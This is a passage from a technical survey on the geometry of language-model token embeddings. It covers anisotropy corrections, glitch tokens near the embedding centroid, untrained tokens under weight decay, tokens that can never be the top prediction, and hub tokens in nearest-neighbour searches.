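Timkey and van Schijndel found standardisation the most reliable correction for hidden states. It brought similarities closer to human ratings in all but the early layers of BERT. Centring helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary so much that they still determine the similarity ranking after centring. Earlier research had concluded that the last layers of language models represent word meaning poorly. After standardisation, those layers matched human ratings about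 as well as the middle layers or better, so the apparent decline came mostly from the similarity measure.

Centring has little effect on the input embeddings of large recent models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average similarity between two tokens is 0.0161 and the standard deviation across pairs is 0.0196, so centring would shift a typical similarity by less than the ordinary variation among unrelated tokens.

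Whitening magnifies the directions with the least variance, which may contain mainly noise. The other methods mostly avoid this problem. Whitening also gives every direction equal variance, and distances in a Gaussian cloud concentrate most when the variances are equal.

### Weighting by frequency and the Park inner product

These corrections normally count every word in the vocabulary once when computing the centroid and covariance. Most of those words are rare in text, which consists mostly of common words, so the centroid of the vocabulary can be far from the average vector in a text. In *Zipfian Whitening*, Yokoi, Bao and colleagues (2024) weighted each word by its frequency when computing both quantities, and found that this outperformed established corrections on standard tasks.

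In the example, suppose "cat" and "car" each make up 45% of the text and "feline" and "automobile" 5% each. The weighted centroid is (12.4, 10), and the weighted standard deviation in the horizontal direction is 1.8. Weighted whitening turns "cat" into (0.33, 1), "feline" into (−3, 1), "car" into (0.33, −1) and "automobile" into (−3, −1). The cosine similarity of "cat" is 0 with "feline", −0.8 with "car" and −0.6 with "automobile", so "feline" is now the closest to "cat". The rare words also have vectors three times as long as the common ones, so they count for more when the word vectors in a sentence are averaged. This is useful because a rare word usually gives more information about the topic.

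Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) reach a form of whitening from a different starting point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They look for an inner product, a generalised dot product, that makes the directions of two concepts perpendicular whenever the concepts can vary independently, as a word's language and its grammatical gender can. For unembedding vectors they propose

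⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ C⁻¹ b,

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. This equals the ordinary dot product after both vectors have been multiplied by C^(−1/2), the rescaling step of whitening. Because they apply it to differences between word vectors, the centroid cancels. Their derivation assumes that independent concepts are also statistically unrelated across the vocabulary, which holds only approximately in any real one. Their experiments on Llama 2 support the approach.

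The Park inner product also removes the ambiguity that Lee and Kondor describe, in which models with the same predictions can differ by an invertible linear map. If the map multiplies every unembedding vector by a matrix A, the covariance C becomes A C Aᵀ, and its inverse cancels A in the inner product. Adding one fixed vector to every unembedding vector changes neither C nor the differences between the vectors. Either change can alter ordinary cosine similarity.

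### Why anisotropy often does no harm

Correcting anisotropy often brings little benefit, although early papers treated it as a defect. In *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) applied several transformations to sentence vectors and compared the changes in isotropy with the changes in how well texts could be grouped by their vectors. Isotropy had only a limited effect on the grouping. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) describes a broad evaluation of correction methods for transformers that found no statistically significant improvement on practical tasks.

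These results conflict less with the gains on word similarity than they seem to. Cosine similarity treats every coordinate the same way, so it cannot give less weight to a large offset or a noisy coordinate. A classifier or a later layer of the model can, because its weights are learned. Much of the evidence that anisotropy is harmful comes from tests that use raw cosine similarity, and the corrections help most in those tests. They can also help classifiers, though. Mu and Viswanath improved text classification in 34 of 40 comparisons, by 2.85% on average.

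*Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) shows that the cosine similarity between two vectors for the same sentence can be a poor guide to whether classifiers trained on them will perform alike. The study compared three vectors for each sentence: the average of its token vectors, the vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence, and the vector of one random token. In the model Electra, the average and the special token's vector were almost perpendicular, yet simple classifiers trained on them did about equally well on a benchmark of 216 linguistic tasks. In RoBERTa, the three vectors had high cosine similarity, but classifiers trained on them performed very differently.

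Angles can still be informative within one model. *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) compared pairs of hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In the later layers, pairs separated by a smaller angle tended to give more similar next-token predictions, while vector length was largely unrelated to the predictions. The study used rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the pairs, so a high average similarity would not hide the relationship.

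According to *Shrink the longest* (2025), earlier work found that hidden states can be strongly anisotropic overall but much closer to isotropic within each cluster. A search for similar words mostly compares vectors within a cluster, where the directions still vary. Bernas and colleagues also cite work showing that perfect isotropy can conflict with clustering and with separating classes by straight boundaries, because vectors spread evenly over all directions cannot also gather into groups. Forcing complete isotropy may therefore remove useful structure along with the offset.

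## Why rare and untrained tokens sit in the middle

Some tokens hardly ever occur in a model's training text. Their vectors often end up close to the centroid of the vocabulary, while those of ordinary words lie much farther out. Such a token is called a glitch token when the model handles it erratically, for example by failing to repeat it. Because its vector is near the centroid, it can be the nearest token to a vector unrelated to it, such as the average of several unrelated words.

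### The strings nearest the cluster centres

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) came across these tokens while optimising prompts for GPT models. They clustered the token embeddings with k-means to see whether related words lie together. K-means assigns each token to the nearest of a set of cluster centres, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats. Many of the clusters made sense, but when they looked up the token nearest to each centre, expecting a typical member, they kept finding the same few strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". These tokens rarely belonged to the clusters whose centres they were nearest to.

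Many of the strings are among the tokens closest to the centroid of all 50,257 tokens. In GPT-J, the 50 closest tokens lie between 0.062 and 0.145 from the centroid, with " SolidGoldMagikarp" at 0.063, while ordinary tokens are about 1 away. The first guess, that the strings had the shortest vectors and so lay closest to the origin, was wrong.

Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and asked ChatGPT to repeat the few thousand that GPT-3 got wrong. ChatGPT failed on 374 of them. Rumbelow and Watkins classed about 133 of these as truly weird, because the models answered with evasions, insults or unrelated words. For example, ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". Many of the other 241 were fragments of familiar words, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty".

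Many of the weird strings seem to come from online shops, Reddit threads and game logs. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the vocabulary came from raw web text and that the models were then trained on more curated text, so a string could have its own token but hardly appear in training. They had no good argument for why this would put a token near the centroid.

### The one-half rule for averages

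A short calculation explains why central tokens are so often nearest to a cluster centre. It is idealised. Measure every vector from the centroid, give every ordinary token length 1, and put one glitch token exactly at the centroid. Let a be the average of m ordinary words. The glitch token's distance from a is then ‖a‖, and the average squared distance from a to the m words is

1 − ‖a‖².

The glitch token is therefore closer to the average than the words themselves typically are whenever ‖a‖² is below one half.

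Unrelated words are nearly perpendicular when measured from the centroid, so the squared length of their average is 1/m:

| Words averaged | Distance to the glitch token | Distance to each word |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

Putting the glitch token 0.06 from the centroid, as in GPT-J, leaves the 0.58 for three words unchanged to two decimals.

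For related words, let c be the average cosine similarity between two different words in the group, again measured from the centroid. Then

‖a‖² = c + (1 − c)/m,

which is close to c for a large cluster. With 100 words and c = 0.3, the cluster's centre is 0.55 from the glitch token and typically 0.83 from its own members. The members are closer only if their similarity averages more than about one half. In the large models that Jia and colleagues measured, even a token's single most similar partner fell short of that on average, so large clusters that tight are probably rare.

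The rule describes the words as a group, so a single word can still be closer to the average than the glitch token is. This happens for a word y exactly when a · y is more than one half. Suppose three of five words are near-synonyms and the other two are unrelated to them and to each other. Then ‖a‖² is 0.44, which is below one half, but each of the three synonyms is 0.49 from the average and the glitch token is 0.66 away.

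The calculation also explains why the strings rarely belonged to the clusters in question. A token at the centroid can be the nearest token to dozens of cluster centres, but k-means assigns it only to the cluster whose centre is closest to it.

### What training does to a token it never sees

In a model with separate input and output tables, a token's input row gets an update from the training text only when the token occurs there. For a token that never occurs, the one remaining influence is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the model's weights by a tiny fraction at every step. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, give the resulting length after T steps as the starting length multiplied by

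(1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ),

where ηₜ is the learning rate at step t and λ is the strength of the decay.

In OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with public training text, each step at the peak learning rate removed 0.004% of the length of an unseen token's embedding row. Over the whole run, the row shrank by a factor of several hundred billion. The released model has 251 rows of almost zero length, 250 of them between 3.2 and 3.5 × 10⁻¹². None of the 251 corresponding tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens, while every token that did occur had a row length between 0.11 and 0.60.

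The softmax, by contrast, updates every unembedding vector at every step. A token that is never the correct answer is only pushed away from the hidden states. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, point out that all untrained tokens therefore get similar updates and end up pointing in a similar direction. If the model uses one table for both embedding and unembedding, these updates also keep the input row from shrinking to nothing. Liu and colleagues searched 291 sets of open model weights for tokens that ordinary text can produce but whose input rows are shorter than 10⁻⁶. They found such tokens in 67 of the 190 models with separate tables and in none of the 101 with a shared one.

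Both processes can leave untrained tokens near the centroid. Each vector can be treated as the sum of a part that training gives to all tokens and a part specific to that token. The specific parts point in mostly unrelated directions and nearly cancel in the average, so the centroid is close to the common part. An untrained token has little except the common part, so it is close to the centroid. This is only a rough argument, because training also pulls ordinary tokens, but not untrained ones, towards the hidden states in which they are correct.

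The position of the centroid itself differs between models. The sheets of measurements *Pythia-1b-deduped* and *OpenLLaMa-3b*, both undated, give the figures for two models to compare with GPT-J:

| Model | Length of centroid | Average distance from centroid | Distance of the ten nearest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1.718 | 1.003 | 0.062–0.063 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.053 | 1.052 | 0.108–0.110 |
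| OpenLLaMA 3B | 0.185 | 1.253 | 0.185 |

OpenLLaMA fits the weight-decay account. The ten tokens nearest its centroid are as far from it as the origin is, as they would be if their vectors were almost zero. These tokens appear as common characters such as "O", "s" and "!", but they are probably untrained spares for raw bytes, because their positions in the vocabulary equal the characters' ASCII codes plus 3. Land and Bartolo found that the tokenisers of Llama 2 and several other families contain such spares, which never appear in tokenised text because each character also has an ordinary token.

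In Pythia, the ten tokens nearest the centroid are whitespace or control characters. They are at least 0.108 from the centroid, which is 0.053 from the origin, so their vectors must be at least 0.055 long. Land and Bartolo attribute this to the training program, which applied weight decay only to the weights used at each step, so the row of an unseen token did not shrink. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay. Version 1.7 did, and its untrained rows are close to zero.

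GPT-J is harder to explain. Land and Bartolo list it as having separate input and output tables, so the softmax should not have moved its input rows, and weight decay would have pulled an unseen row towards the origin. Yet the glitch tokens, like the centroid, are about 1.7 from the origin. If the training program had added one learned vector to every row, that would explain the distance, but the measurements cannot confirm this. The 28 tokens nearest the centroid are all between 0.0618 and 0.0643 from it, as expected if they started as small random vectors around a common point and training never moved them.

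A near-zero input vector does little harm in most transformers, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens in the first layer. Some newer models replace part or all of the attention with gates that depend on the current token. A near-zero vector keeps these gates almost closed, and RMSNorm cannot restore the vector's length because of the small constant it includes to prevent division by zero. When Liu and colleagues continued training one such model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, on Telugu text, tokens with near-zero vectors produced gradients so large that the arithmetic overflowed, and about 20% of the training steps lost their updates.

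### Frequency, length and cosine similarity

Among tokens that occurred in training, embedding length still depends on frequency. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) estimated token frequencies from 540 MB of public text and compared them with the lengths of the input embeddings in four recent open models. As a baseline they used untrained rows, such as those that only pad the embedding table to a convenient size.

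| Model | Untrained rows | Ordinary tokens (median) | Length as frequency rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.228 | 0.93 | rises from 0.78 to 1.11, then falls to 1.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.199 | 0.89 | peaks at 0.96, then falls to 0.79 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 0 | 0.81 | peaks at 0.86, then falls |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 0.019 | 1.60 | rises from 1.57 to 1.75 |

In Qwen3.8-27B the longest vectors belong to tokens with a frequency of about 1 in 5,600, and in Qwen3.5-9B to tokens about 30 times rarer. The most frequent tokens have shorter vectors, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a pull towards the mean direction. Length therefore separates untrained tokens from trained ones but cannot reliably separate common tokens from very common ones. The pattern holds only in the input table. In Qwen3.8-27B, the length of a token's unembedding vector had a correlation of just 0.03 with its frequency.

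The baseline identified untrained tokens accurately. All four vocabularies have a token for each of the 256 bytes, 13 of which never occur in valid text. In every model, the tokens for these 13 bytes had much shorter vectors than those for the other non-ASCII bytes.

Cosine similarity depends on frequency too. In OLMo v1.7, Land and Bartolo compared each token's unembedding vector with the average vector of a set of known untrained tokens. The rarer a token was in the training text, the higher its cosine similarity to that average tended to be, across ten orders of magnitude in frequency. *To See the Unseen* (2026) found that in four sizes of Gemma 3, 99 deliberately unused tokens were more similar to each other than 100 randomly chosen used tokens were. The difference was greater in the models with fewer dimensions. The unused tokens are similar because they weren't trained, so their similarity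 doesn't reflect their meaning. This similarity may also make them hard to tell apart. When the researchers fine-tuned the 1B model on logic puzzles, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with unused tokens as symbols, compared with about 500 for letters or adjectives.

Distances between rare tokens are less reliable in general, because the error margin in Wang's theorem, √(ε/p), grows as the rarer token's probability p falls. The training loss weights mistakes about a token's contexts by the token's frequency, so a small total error ε can hide a large one for a rare token. If ε were 0.00001, the margin would be 0.1 for a token that appears once in every 1,000 tokens and 3.2 for one that appears once in a million. The theorem's measure of context difference runs only from 0 to 1, so with a margin of 3.2, accurate prediction no longer guarantees that the distances are right, though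 they may be.

### Tokens that can never be the top prediction

The convex hull of a set of vectors is the region made up of all their weighted averages. If a token's score is purely the dot product of its unembedding vector with the final hidden state, a token whose vector lies strictly inside the convex hull of the others can never get the highest score.

1. Because u₀ is strictly inside the hull, a small enough step from it in the direction of h stays inside. For some t > 0, the point u₀ + th is therefore a weighted average of the other tokens' vectors.
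2. The dot product of that point with h is the same weighted average of the other tokens' scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.
3. That dot product is also u₀ · h + t‖h‖², which is more than u₀ · h, the token's own score.

Some other token therefore scores strictly higher for any nonzero h. The model can still sample the interior token, but always with a probability below one half. The proof fails if the model adds a separate constant, called a bias, to each token's score, because a large bias can give an interior token the highest score.

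A token close to the centroid is not necessarily inside the hull. For 50,257 random vectors of length 1 around the centroid in 4,096 dimensions, the components along any given direction have a standard deviation of 1/64, or 0.016. The largest component is typically about 4.2 standard deviations, or 0.066. The hull therefore extends no more than about 0.07 from the centroid in a typical direction, even though all its corners are 1 away. By this idealised estimate, a token 0.06 from the centroid could be just inside or just outside the hull.

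One experiment drew 3 million random directions, used each in place of a hidden state in GPT-J, and recorded which token's embedding had the largest dot product with it. Of the 50,257 tokens, 510 never had the largest. These included 85 of the 133 tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins had classed as truly weird, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp". In a control run with random vectors in place of the embeddings, every vector had the largest dot product between 16 and 146 times, so chance cannot explain the 510 tokens that never did.

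The other 48 weird tokens won at least once, so they are not inside the hull. The result is evidence, but not proof, that the 85 are inside it. A token just outside the hull and near the centroid wins only when the direction is close to its own, and 3 million random directions in 4,096 dimensions would almost certainly include none that close.

The test is also weak evidence of what GPT-J can output. Of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary, which are single letters, digits and punctuation marks, 72 never won. At most 52 of the 93 are letters, so at least 20 of the 72 are digits or punctuation marks, which a language model has to produce regularly. GPT-J can produce them because it scores tokens with a separate output table and adds a bias. The hull argument applies more directly to models like GPT-2, which use the same table for input and output.

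Demeter and colleagues raised the problem of interior tokens in 2020 under the name "stolen probability". *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas and colleagues, 2022) later found that the problem is rare in practice. An unargmaxable class is a token that can never come first. Its rarity is unsurprising in high dimensions. Nearly all of 50,000 random points in a plane lie inside their convex hull, but in the 4,096-dimensional control run all 50,257 points were corners, since each came first at least 16 times.

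A simpler possible reason that a model fails to repeat a glitch token is that the token's input vector contains almost nothing to identify it. The model may still be able to produce the token. Liu and colleagues sampled 979 tokens with near-zero input vectors and found that 92% had an unembedding vector at least 0.3 times the median length.

### Finding glitch tokens

Land and Bartolo turned these geometric traces into an automatic search:

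- They first set aside tokens that the tokeniser can never produce from text, and tokens that are incomplete characters.
- They then rank the rest by how untrained they look. For models with separate tables, the measure is the length of the input embedding. For models with one table, it is the cosine similarity to the average of known unused tokens.
- They test the top 2% with prompts that ask for a repetition, and confirm a token if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

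In OLMo v1.7, testing the whole vocabulary confirmed 191 tokens, and testing only the top 2% found 175 of them. In most models the method confirms between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. The number depends heavily on whether the tokeniser and the model learned from similar text:

| Model | Tokeniser | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2's | 200 | 999 |
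| GPT-NeoX 20B | its own | 10 | 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 | 993 |

GPT-NeoX's tokeniser and model were trained on the same data set, while GPT-J and OLMo use tokenisers built for other text. Land and Bartolo traced several long glitch tokens to a single document, which demonstrated the maximum length of variable names in Java. *From Where Words Come* (2026) finds that 44% of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, a model for code, come from variable names and their parts.

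Later methods rely more on the model's behaviour. *GlitchMiner* (2024) searches for tokens that make the model's predictions most uncertain. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes two other methods. GlitchHunter builds a graph of token embeddings and looks for clusters in it, and GlitchProber relies on unusual attention patterns and activations in the middle layers.

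These methods need access to the model, but a company's open model can reveal the weak tokens of its closed ones if they share a vocabulary. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* applies this idea to OpenAI's open model GPT-oss, which shares its vocabulary with GPT-5. When asked to repeat one of these tokens, a string of Cyrillic letters, GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word for "people". A reader objected that many things influence an embedding's length, and that the weight-decay explanation assumes separate tables.

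*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a much looser definition, counting a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. In ten models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, between 11.86% and 19.50% of the vocabulary met this definition. Mistral 7B had 6,240 such tokens, while Land and Bartolo had confirmed 53 in a slightly later version. Most of the difference must come from the definition, because a model can misspell a token or miscount its letters even if it has seen the token often. Depending on the model, 15% to 29% of the glitch tokens failed only the counting test.

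Tang and colleagues repair these tokens without changing the model. They replace each one with a sequence of other tokens that spells the same text, which they choose by testing how well the model handles it. This fixed 85% of the tokens on average. One model interpreted the single token "fortawesome", which refers to an icon library, as a fort-building game, but answered correctly after the replacement.

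Counting the tokens in the training text can also prevent the problem. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports that many of the 131,072 tokens in the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model never occurred in its training text. Some were the digits of Indian scripts. Others were tabs and Windows line endings in program code, which an earlier clean-up step had removed. The developers added text containing the missing code tokens, and they recommend checking the count of every token before training starts.

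## Hubs in language models, harmful and harmless

A glitch token near the centroid can be the nearest neighbour of thousands of other tokens by Euclidean distance. This does not disturb the model's own predictions, because the model scores tokens by dot product. Dot-product scoring produces hubs too, but they are mostly common words, which are sensible predictions. People who study or reuse the vectors do search by Euclidean distance, and the hubs they find are mostly junk tokens.

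### Three comparisons in five models

Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in OPT 6.7B, Llama 3 8B, Pythia 6.9B, OLMo 7B and Mistral 7B. They took 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of Bookcorpus (books), WikiText-103 (Wikipedia) and Pile10k (a sample of the mixed text on which Pythia was trained). Each passage, or context, starts and ends at a random point in a text. Its vector is the last layer's hidden state for its last token.

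They compared contexts with tokens, as the model does when it predicts, then contexts with each other, and finally the unembedding vectors of tokens with each other. In each case they set k to 10 and counted a point as a hub if its k-occurrence was at least 100. In the first comparison, the neighbour lists of 50,000 contexts, with ten tokens each, have 500,000 places. An equal share for each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would be 10 places, so a hub has at least ten times an equal share. Llama has 128,256 tokens, so an equal share is only about 4 places.

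### Probability distance

For the first comparison, Nielsen and colleagues define the probability distance between a context and a token as

1 − (the probability that the model gives the token after that context).

A token that the model gives probability 1 is at distance 0, and one with probability 0 is at distance 1. The ten nearest tokens are the ten most probable.

They prove that this distance does not concentrate as the dimension grows, unless the predictions become uniform, with every token equally likely after every context. The proof works out the relative variance of the distance:

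1. The probabilities after any context add up to 1, so with v tokens their average is 1/v. The mean distance is therefore 1 − 1/v, whatever the model predicts and however many dimensions it has.
2. The variance of the distance is the average of (p − 1/v)² over all contexts and tokens, where p is the predicted probability. This measures how far the predictions are from uniform, and it goes to zero only if they become uniform.
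3. By Durrant and Kabán's theorem, distances cannot concentrate unless the relative variance goes to zero.

Real predictions are far from uniform. On a scale where 0 is uniform and about 1 is complete certainty, the five models' predictions averaged between 0.35 and 0.45.

The theorem concerns a limit and does not imply that probability distances are widely spread. Suppose a model with 50,000 tokens is always certain of the next one. One token is then at distance 0 and all the others are at distance 1, so the standard deviation is only 0.4% of the mean, compared with 1.1% for Euclidean distances in a round Gaussian cloud with 4,096 dimensions. The nearest token is still easy to identify because it is much closer than the rest. Some distances in the measured distributions also reach down to zero.

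### Common words as prediction hubs

The theorem does not rule out hubs, and all five models have very large ones. The skewness of the k-occurrences was above 40 for every model and text source, and reached 90 for Llama on Wikipedia text. Each combination of model and text source had about 500 hubs. The largest hub was among the ten most probable tokens for 23% to 39% of the contexts, always more than 10,000 contexts. In Pythia, hubs made up about 1% of the vocabulary but filled 65% of the places on the neighbour lists for Pile10k and 83% for Bookcorpus.

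These prediction hubs are frequent tokens. "The", "and", the comma, the full stop and the line break are the top hubs in nearly every model. The rank correlation between a hub's k-occurrence and its frequency in the source of the contexts was at least 0.63. The correlation was weaker with frequencies from other sources. For Pythia's predictions on Pile10k, it was 0.71 with frequencies from Pile10k, 0.45 with those from WikiText and 0.25 with those from Bookcorpus.

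Nielsen and colleagues conclude that the hubs adapt to the text at hand, but the gap between the correlations of 0.71 and 0.25 overstates the evidence for this. Bookcorpus is entirely in lower case, so tokens such as "The" have a frequency of zero there, which lowers the correlation for reasons unrelated to the model. Token frequencies from Pythia's full training text gave a correlation of 0.70 on Pile10k and 0.66 on Bookcorpus, compared with 0.72 for Bookcorpus's own frequencies. The hubs do adapt somewhat, but overall frequency in the training text accounts for most of the pattern.

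Predictions were also more accurate when the top token was a hub. Pythia's accuracy on Pile10k was 39% for hubs and 28% for other tokens, and accuracy was 5 to 11 percentage points higher for hubs in all 15 combinations of model and source. Hubness may not be the cause, because common words may simply be easier to predict, but the results show that the hubs are usually reasonable candidates, unlike a glitch token that happens to be near the centroid.

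### How models come to favour common words

Training snapshots from Pythia's developers show that prediction hubs appear before they closely match word frequency. After 512 training steps, the skewness was already above 54 for all three sources. The correlation with frequency on Bookcorpus was 0.39 at that point, 0.62 after 4,000 steps and 0.72 at the end of training.

A similar sequence appears across the layers of a trained model. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues used a learned linear map to translate the hidden state at each layer into a provisional prediction. The ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of these predictions at Pythia 6.9B's first layer, but about a third of the final predictions. Around 80% of the first layer's guesses at these ten tokens changed by the last layer. With no information yet from the context, a model's best guess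 is a common word. The linear map was trained to match the final prediction, so some of this preference for common tokens could come from the map, although Gupta and colleagues ran control experiments on it and stand by their interpretation.

Part of the mechanism in the last layer is a handful of coordinates with extreme values. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They looked for coordinates whose typical size, across 50,000 contexts, was among the largest 1% of all values in the last layer. They found between 4 and 38 per model, out of 3,584 to 5,120. Pythia 12B has 36, and the researchers tested them by setting coordinates to zero:

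| Coordinates kept in Pythia 12B | Accuracy | Different tokens predicted |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,120 | 43.0% | 7,504 |
| All except the 36 | 34.3% | 11,116 |
| Only the 36 | 4.7% | 195 |

With only those 36 coordinates left, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 contexts. Removing 36 random coordinates instead of those changed the accuracy by no more than 0.1 points.

The 36 coordinates raise the score of "the" by about the same amount in every context. Even where Pythia correctly continues with "States", they add about 5 to the score of "the", but the other coordinates together add more to the score of "States". This fits the prediction hubs well, since a constant increase would keep common words near the top of the list even when another token scores highest.

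Extreme coordinates cannot be the whole explanation for prediction hubs. Five of the eight models clearly fit it, but OPT 13B, Gemma 9B and Stable LM 12B do not, and the smaller OPT 6.7B has prediction hubs as large as those of the other models. In Pythia 12B, extreme coordinates become numerous only after about 3,000 training steps, while the smaller Pythia already had prediction hubs after 512 steps. Nielsen and colleagues say that these hubs still have no causal explanation.

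### Contexts that are close to unrelated contexts

Nielsen and colleagues found that Euclidean distances between contexts concentrated in all five models, though less tightly than in a Gaussian cloud. For Pythia on Bookcorpus, every distance was above 15 and only two were below 20. These hubs were smaller than the prediction hubs. Pythia's largest on Pile10k had a k-occurrence of 887, and the skewness was 12. In OLMo and Llama the skewness was mostly between 3 and 4.

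These hubs connect unrelated texts. One of Pythia's hubs is a list of references on packing boxes into bins, and its neighbours include a passage about a communications graduate in Brazil and one about land that passed to a church. The next words also differ, "2013" for the hub and "Rio" and "Company" for these two neighbours, so a shared prediction doesn't explain the closeness. Several of Mistral's hubs are garbled text, such as "He loads prepare a heavy energy for page". The judgement that the neighbours are unrelated comes from reading examples, not from a measurement.

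Training creates this kind of hub. Pythia had none among the Pile10k contexts at step 512, 77 at step 4,000, and 404 at the end of training.

Replacing Euclidean distance with the model's own formula, a dot product followed by a softmax, does not solve the problem. The same nine of OPT's 50,000 contexts were on nearly every context's neighbour list. This is probably an artefact, because a context's dot product with itself was usually so much larger than its dot products with other contexts that their probabilities would round to zero. A program that breaks ties by position would then return the same nine every time. Among tokens, the softmax gave nearly uniform probabilities, the one case that the theorem excludes.

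### Junk hubs in the unembedding table

Nielsen and colleagues found the largest harmful hubs when they compared the unembedding vectors with each other. The table shows the results for Euclidean distance, and the skewness after scaling every vector to length 1.

| Model | Distances concentrate | Skewness | Largest k-occurrence | Skewness at length 1 | Typical hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | yes | 28 | 7,010 | 16 | line breaks followed by many spaces |
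| OPT | yes | 134 | 49,567 | 188 | padding token, "madeupword0000" |
| OLMo | no | 48 | 16,758 | 3 | fragments such as "glimp" and "taxp" |
| Mistral | no | 56 | 15,492 | 48 | Cyrillic letters and fragments |
| Llama | no | 120 | 75,630 | 52 | brackets with line breaks, rows of block characters |

OPT's top hub is its padding token, which only fills empty space in a batch of texts. The token with the largest k-occurrence is among the ten nearest neighbours of about 99% of the vocabulary. The hubs' k-occurrences had almost no positive correlation with token frequency, with values from −0.45 to 0.05 for Euclidean distance. Most of Pythia's hubs never occur in Pile10k.

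Untrained tokens tend to lie near the centroid, which would make them hubs. Strings such as "madeupword0000" are obvious candidates for untrained tokens, but OLMo's hubs are not, because "glimp" and "taxp" are the beginnings of "glimpse" and "taxpayer", which must have appeared in its training data.

### Hubs without concentration

The rows for OLMo, Mistral and Llama are surprising because these models have large hubs even though their distances range down to zero. Nielsen and colleagues leave this for future work.

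Variation in length alone could produce hubs without concentrated distances. Suppose all the vectors are perpendicular to each other and their lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two vectors with lengths a and b are then √(a² + b²) apart, so the distances range from almost 0 to 1.41 and do not concentrate. But every token's ten nearest neighbours are the ten shortest other vectors, which makes the shortest vectors hubs for the entire vocabulary. Scaling all vectors to length 1 would remove the hubs.

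OLMo behaves like this example. Scaling reduced its hubs from 182 to 2. In Mistral and Llama the skewness stayed around 50 after scaling, so length cannot be the main cause there, and the vectors' directions must also be crowded. Pythia's snapshots suggest that the two causes develop at different times. At step 512 it had 849 hubs by Euclidean distance and none after scaling. Hubs that survive scaling first appeared in the step 64,000 snapshot, which had 8, and the finished model had 213.

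The unused tokens of Gemma 3 are crowded in this way. *To See the Unseen* reports that their average cosine similarity to each other was between 0.29 and 0.79, depending on model size, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 among used tokens. This crowding alone would only make the unused tokens neighbours of each other. To become hubs for ordinary words, they must also be closer to those words than the words are to each other.

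Quemy showed that short vectors have this effect in input tables, but did not study unembedding vectors. Quemy also found that short vectors are not always junk. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the shortest input embeddings tend to belong to frequent tokens. Still, 50 of the 97 glitch tokens that Land and Bartolo's method confirmed in GPT-2 were among the shortest tenth, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

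### Newer models

Similar strings are the main hubs in the input embeddings of more recent models. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) linked two tokens whenever their cosine similarity exceeded a threshold, set for each model so that a token had about two links on average. The six models included Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20B. In each model, at least 99 of the 100 tokens with the most links contained no letter or digit. They were closing brackets, semicolons and quotation marks joined to line breaks.

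Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real embeddings produced a similar range of link counts, with a few vectors having far more links than the rest, so the existence of hubs does not show that the model has learned anything special about these tokens. Links between the real embeddings formed many small groups, while links between the random vectors formed much larger ones. Between 26% and 42% of the links between real embeddings connected tokens that differ only in capitalization or surrounding spaces.

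A punctuation token can have many links because the vocabulary contains dozens of near-copies of it, so some of these hubs may not be neighbours of unrelated words. But Nielsen and colleagues' lists include each token's ten nearest neighbours regardless of distance, which makes unrelated neighbours more likely.

Hu also tested whether the model depends on these links. Turning every input embedding of Qwen3-8B by about 8 degrees, away from its neighbours, removed 92% of the links, while turning them by the same amount in random directions removed only 9%. The model remained fluent after the first change, and on two prompts its output was no more repetitive than after the random one. This is limited evidence, but it supports the view that hubs in the embedding table are a problem for people who search it and not for the model.

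### Tokens near a random direction

A search for the ten tokens most similar to a query by cosine similarity returns ten tokens even when the query is a random vector. In GPT-2 Large, whose embeddings have 1,280 coordinates, the tokens returned for a random vector usually have no obvious connection. One list contained both "female" and "alt", whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of only 0.06. In perhaps one list out of five, many of the tokens share something, such as being third-person singular verbs.

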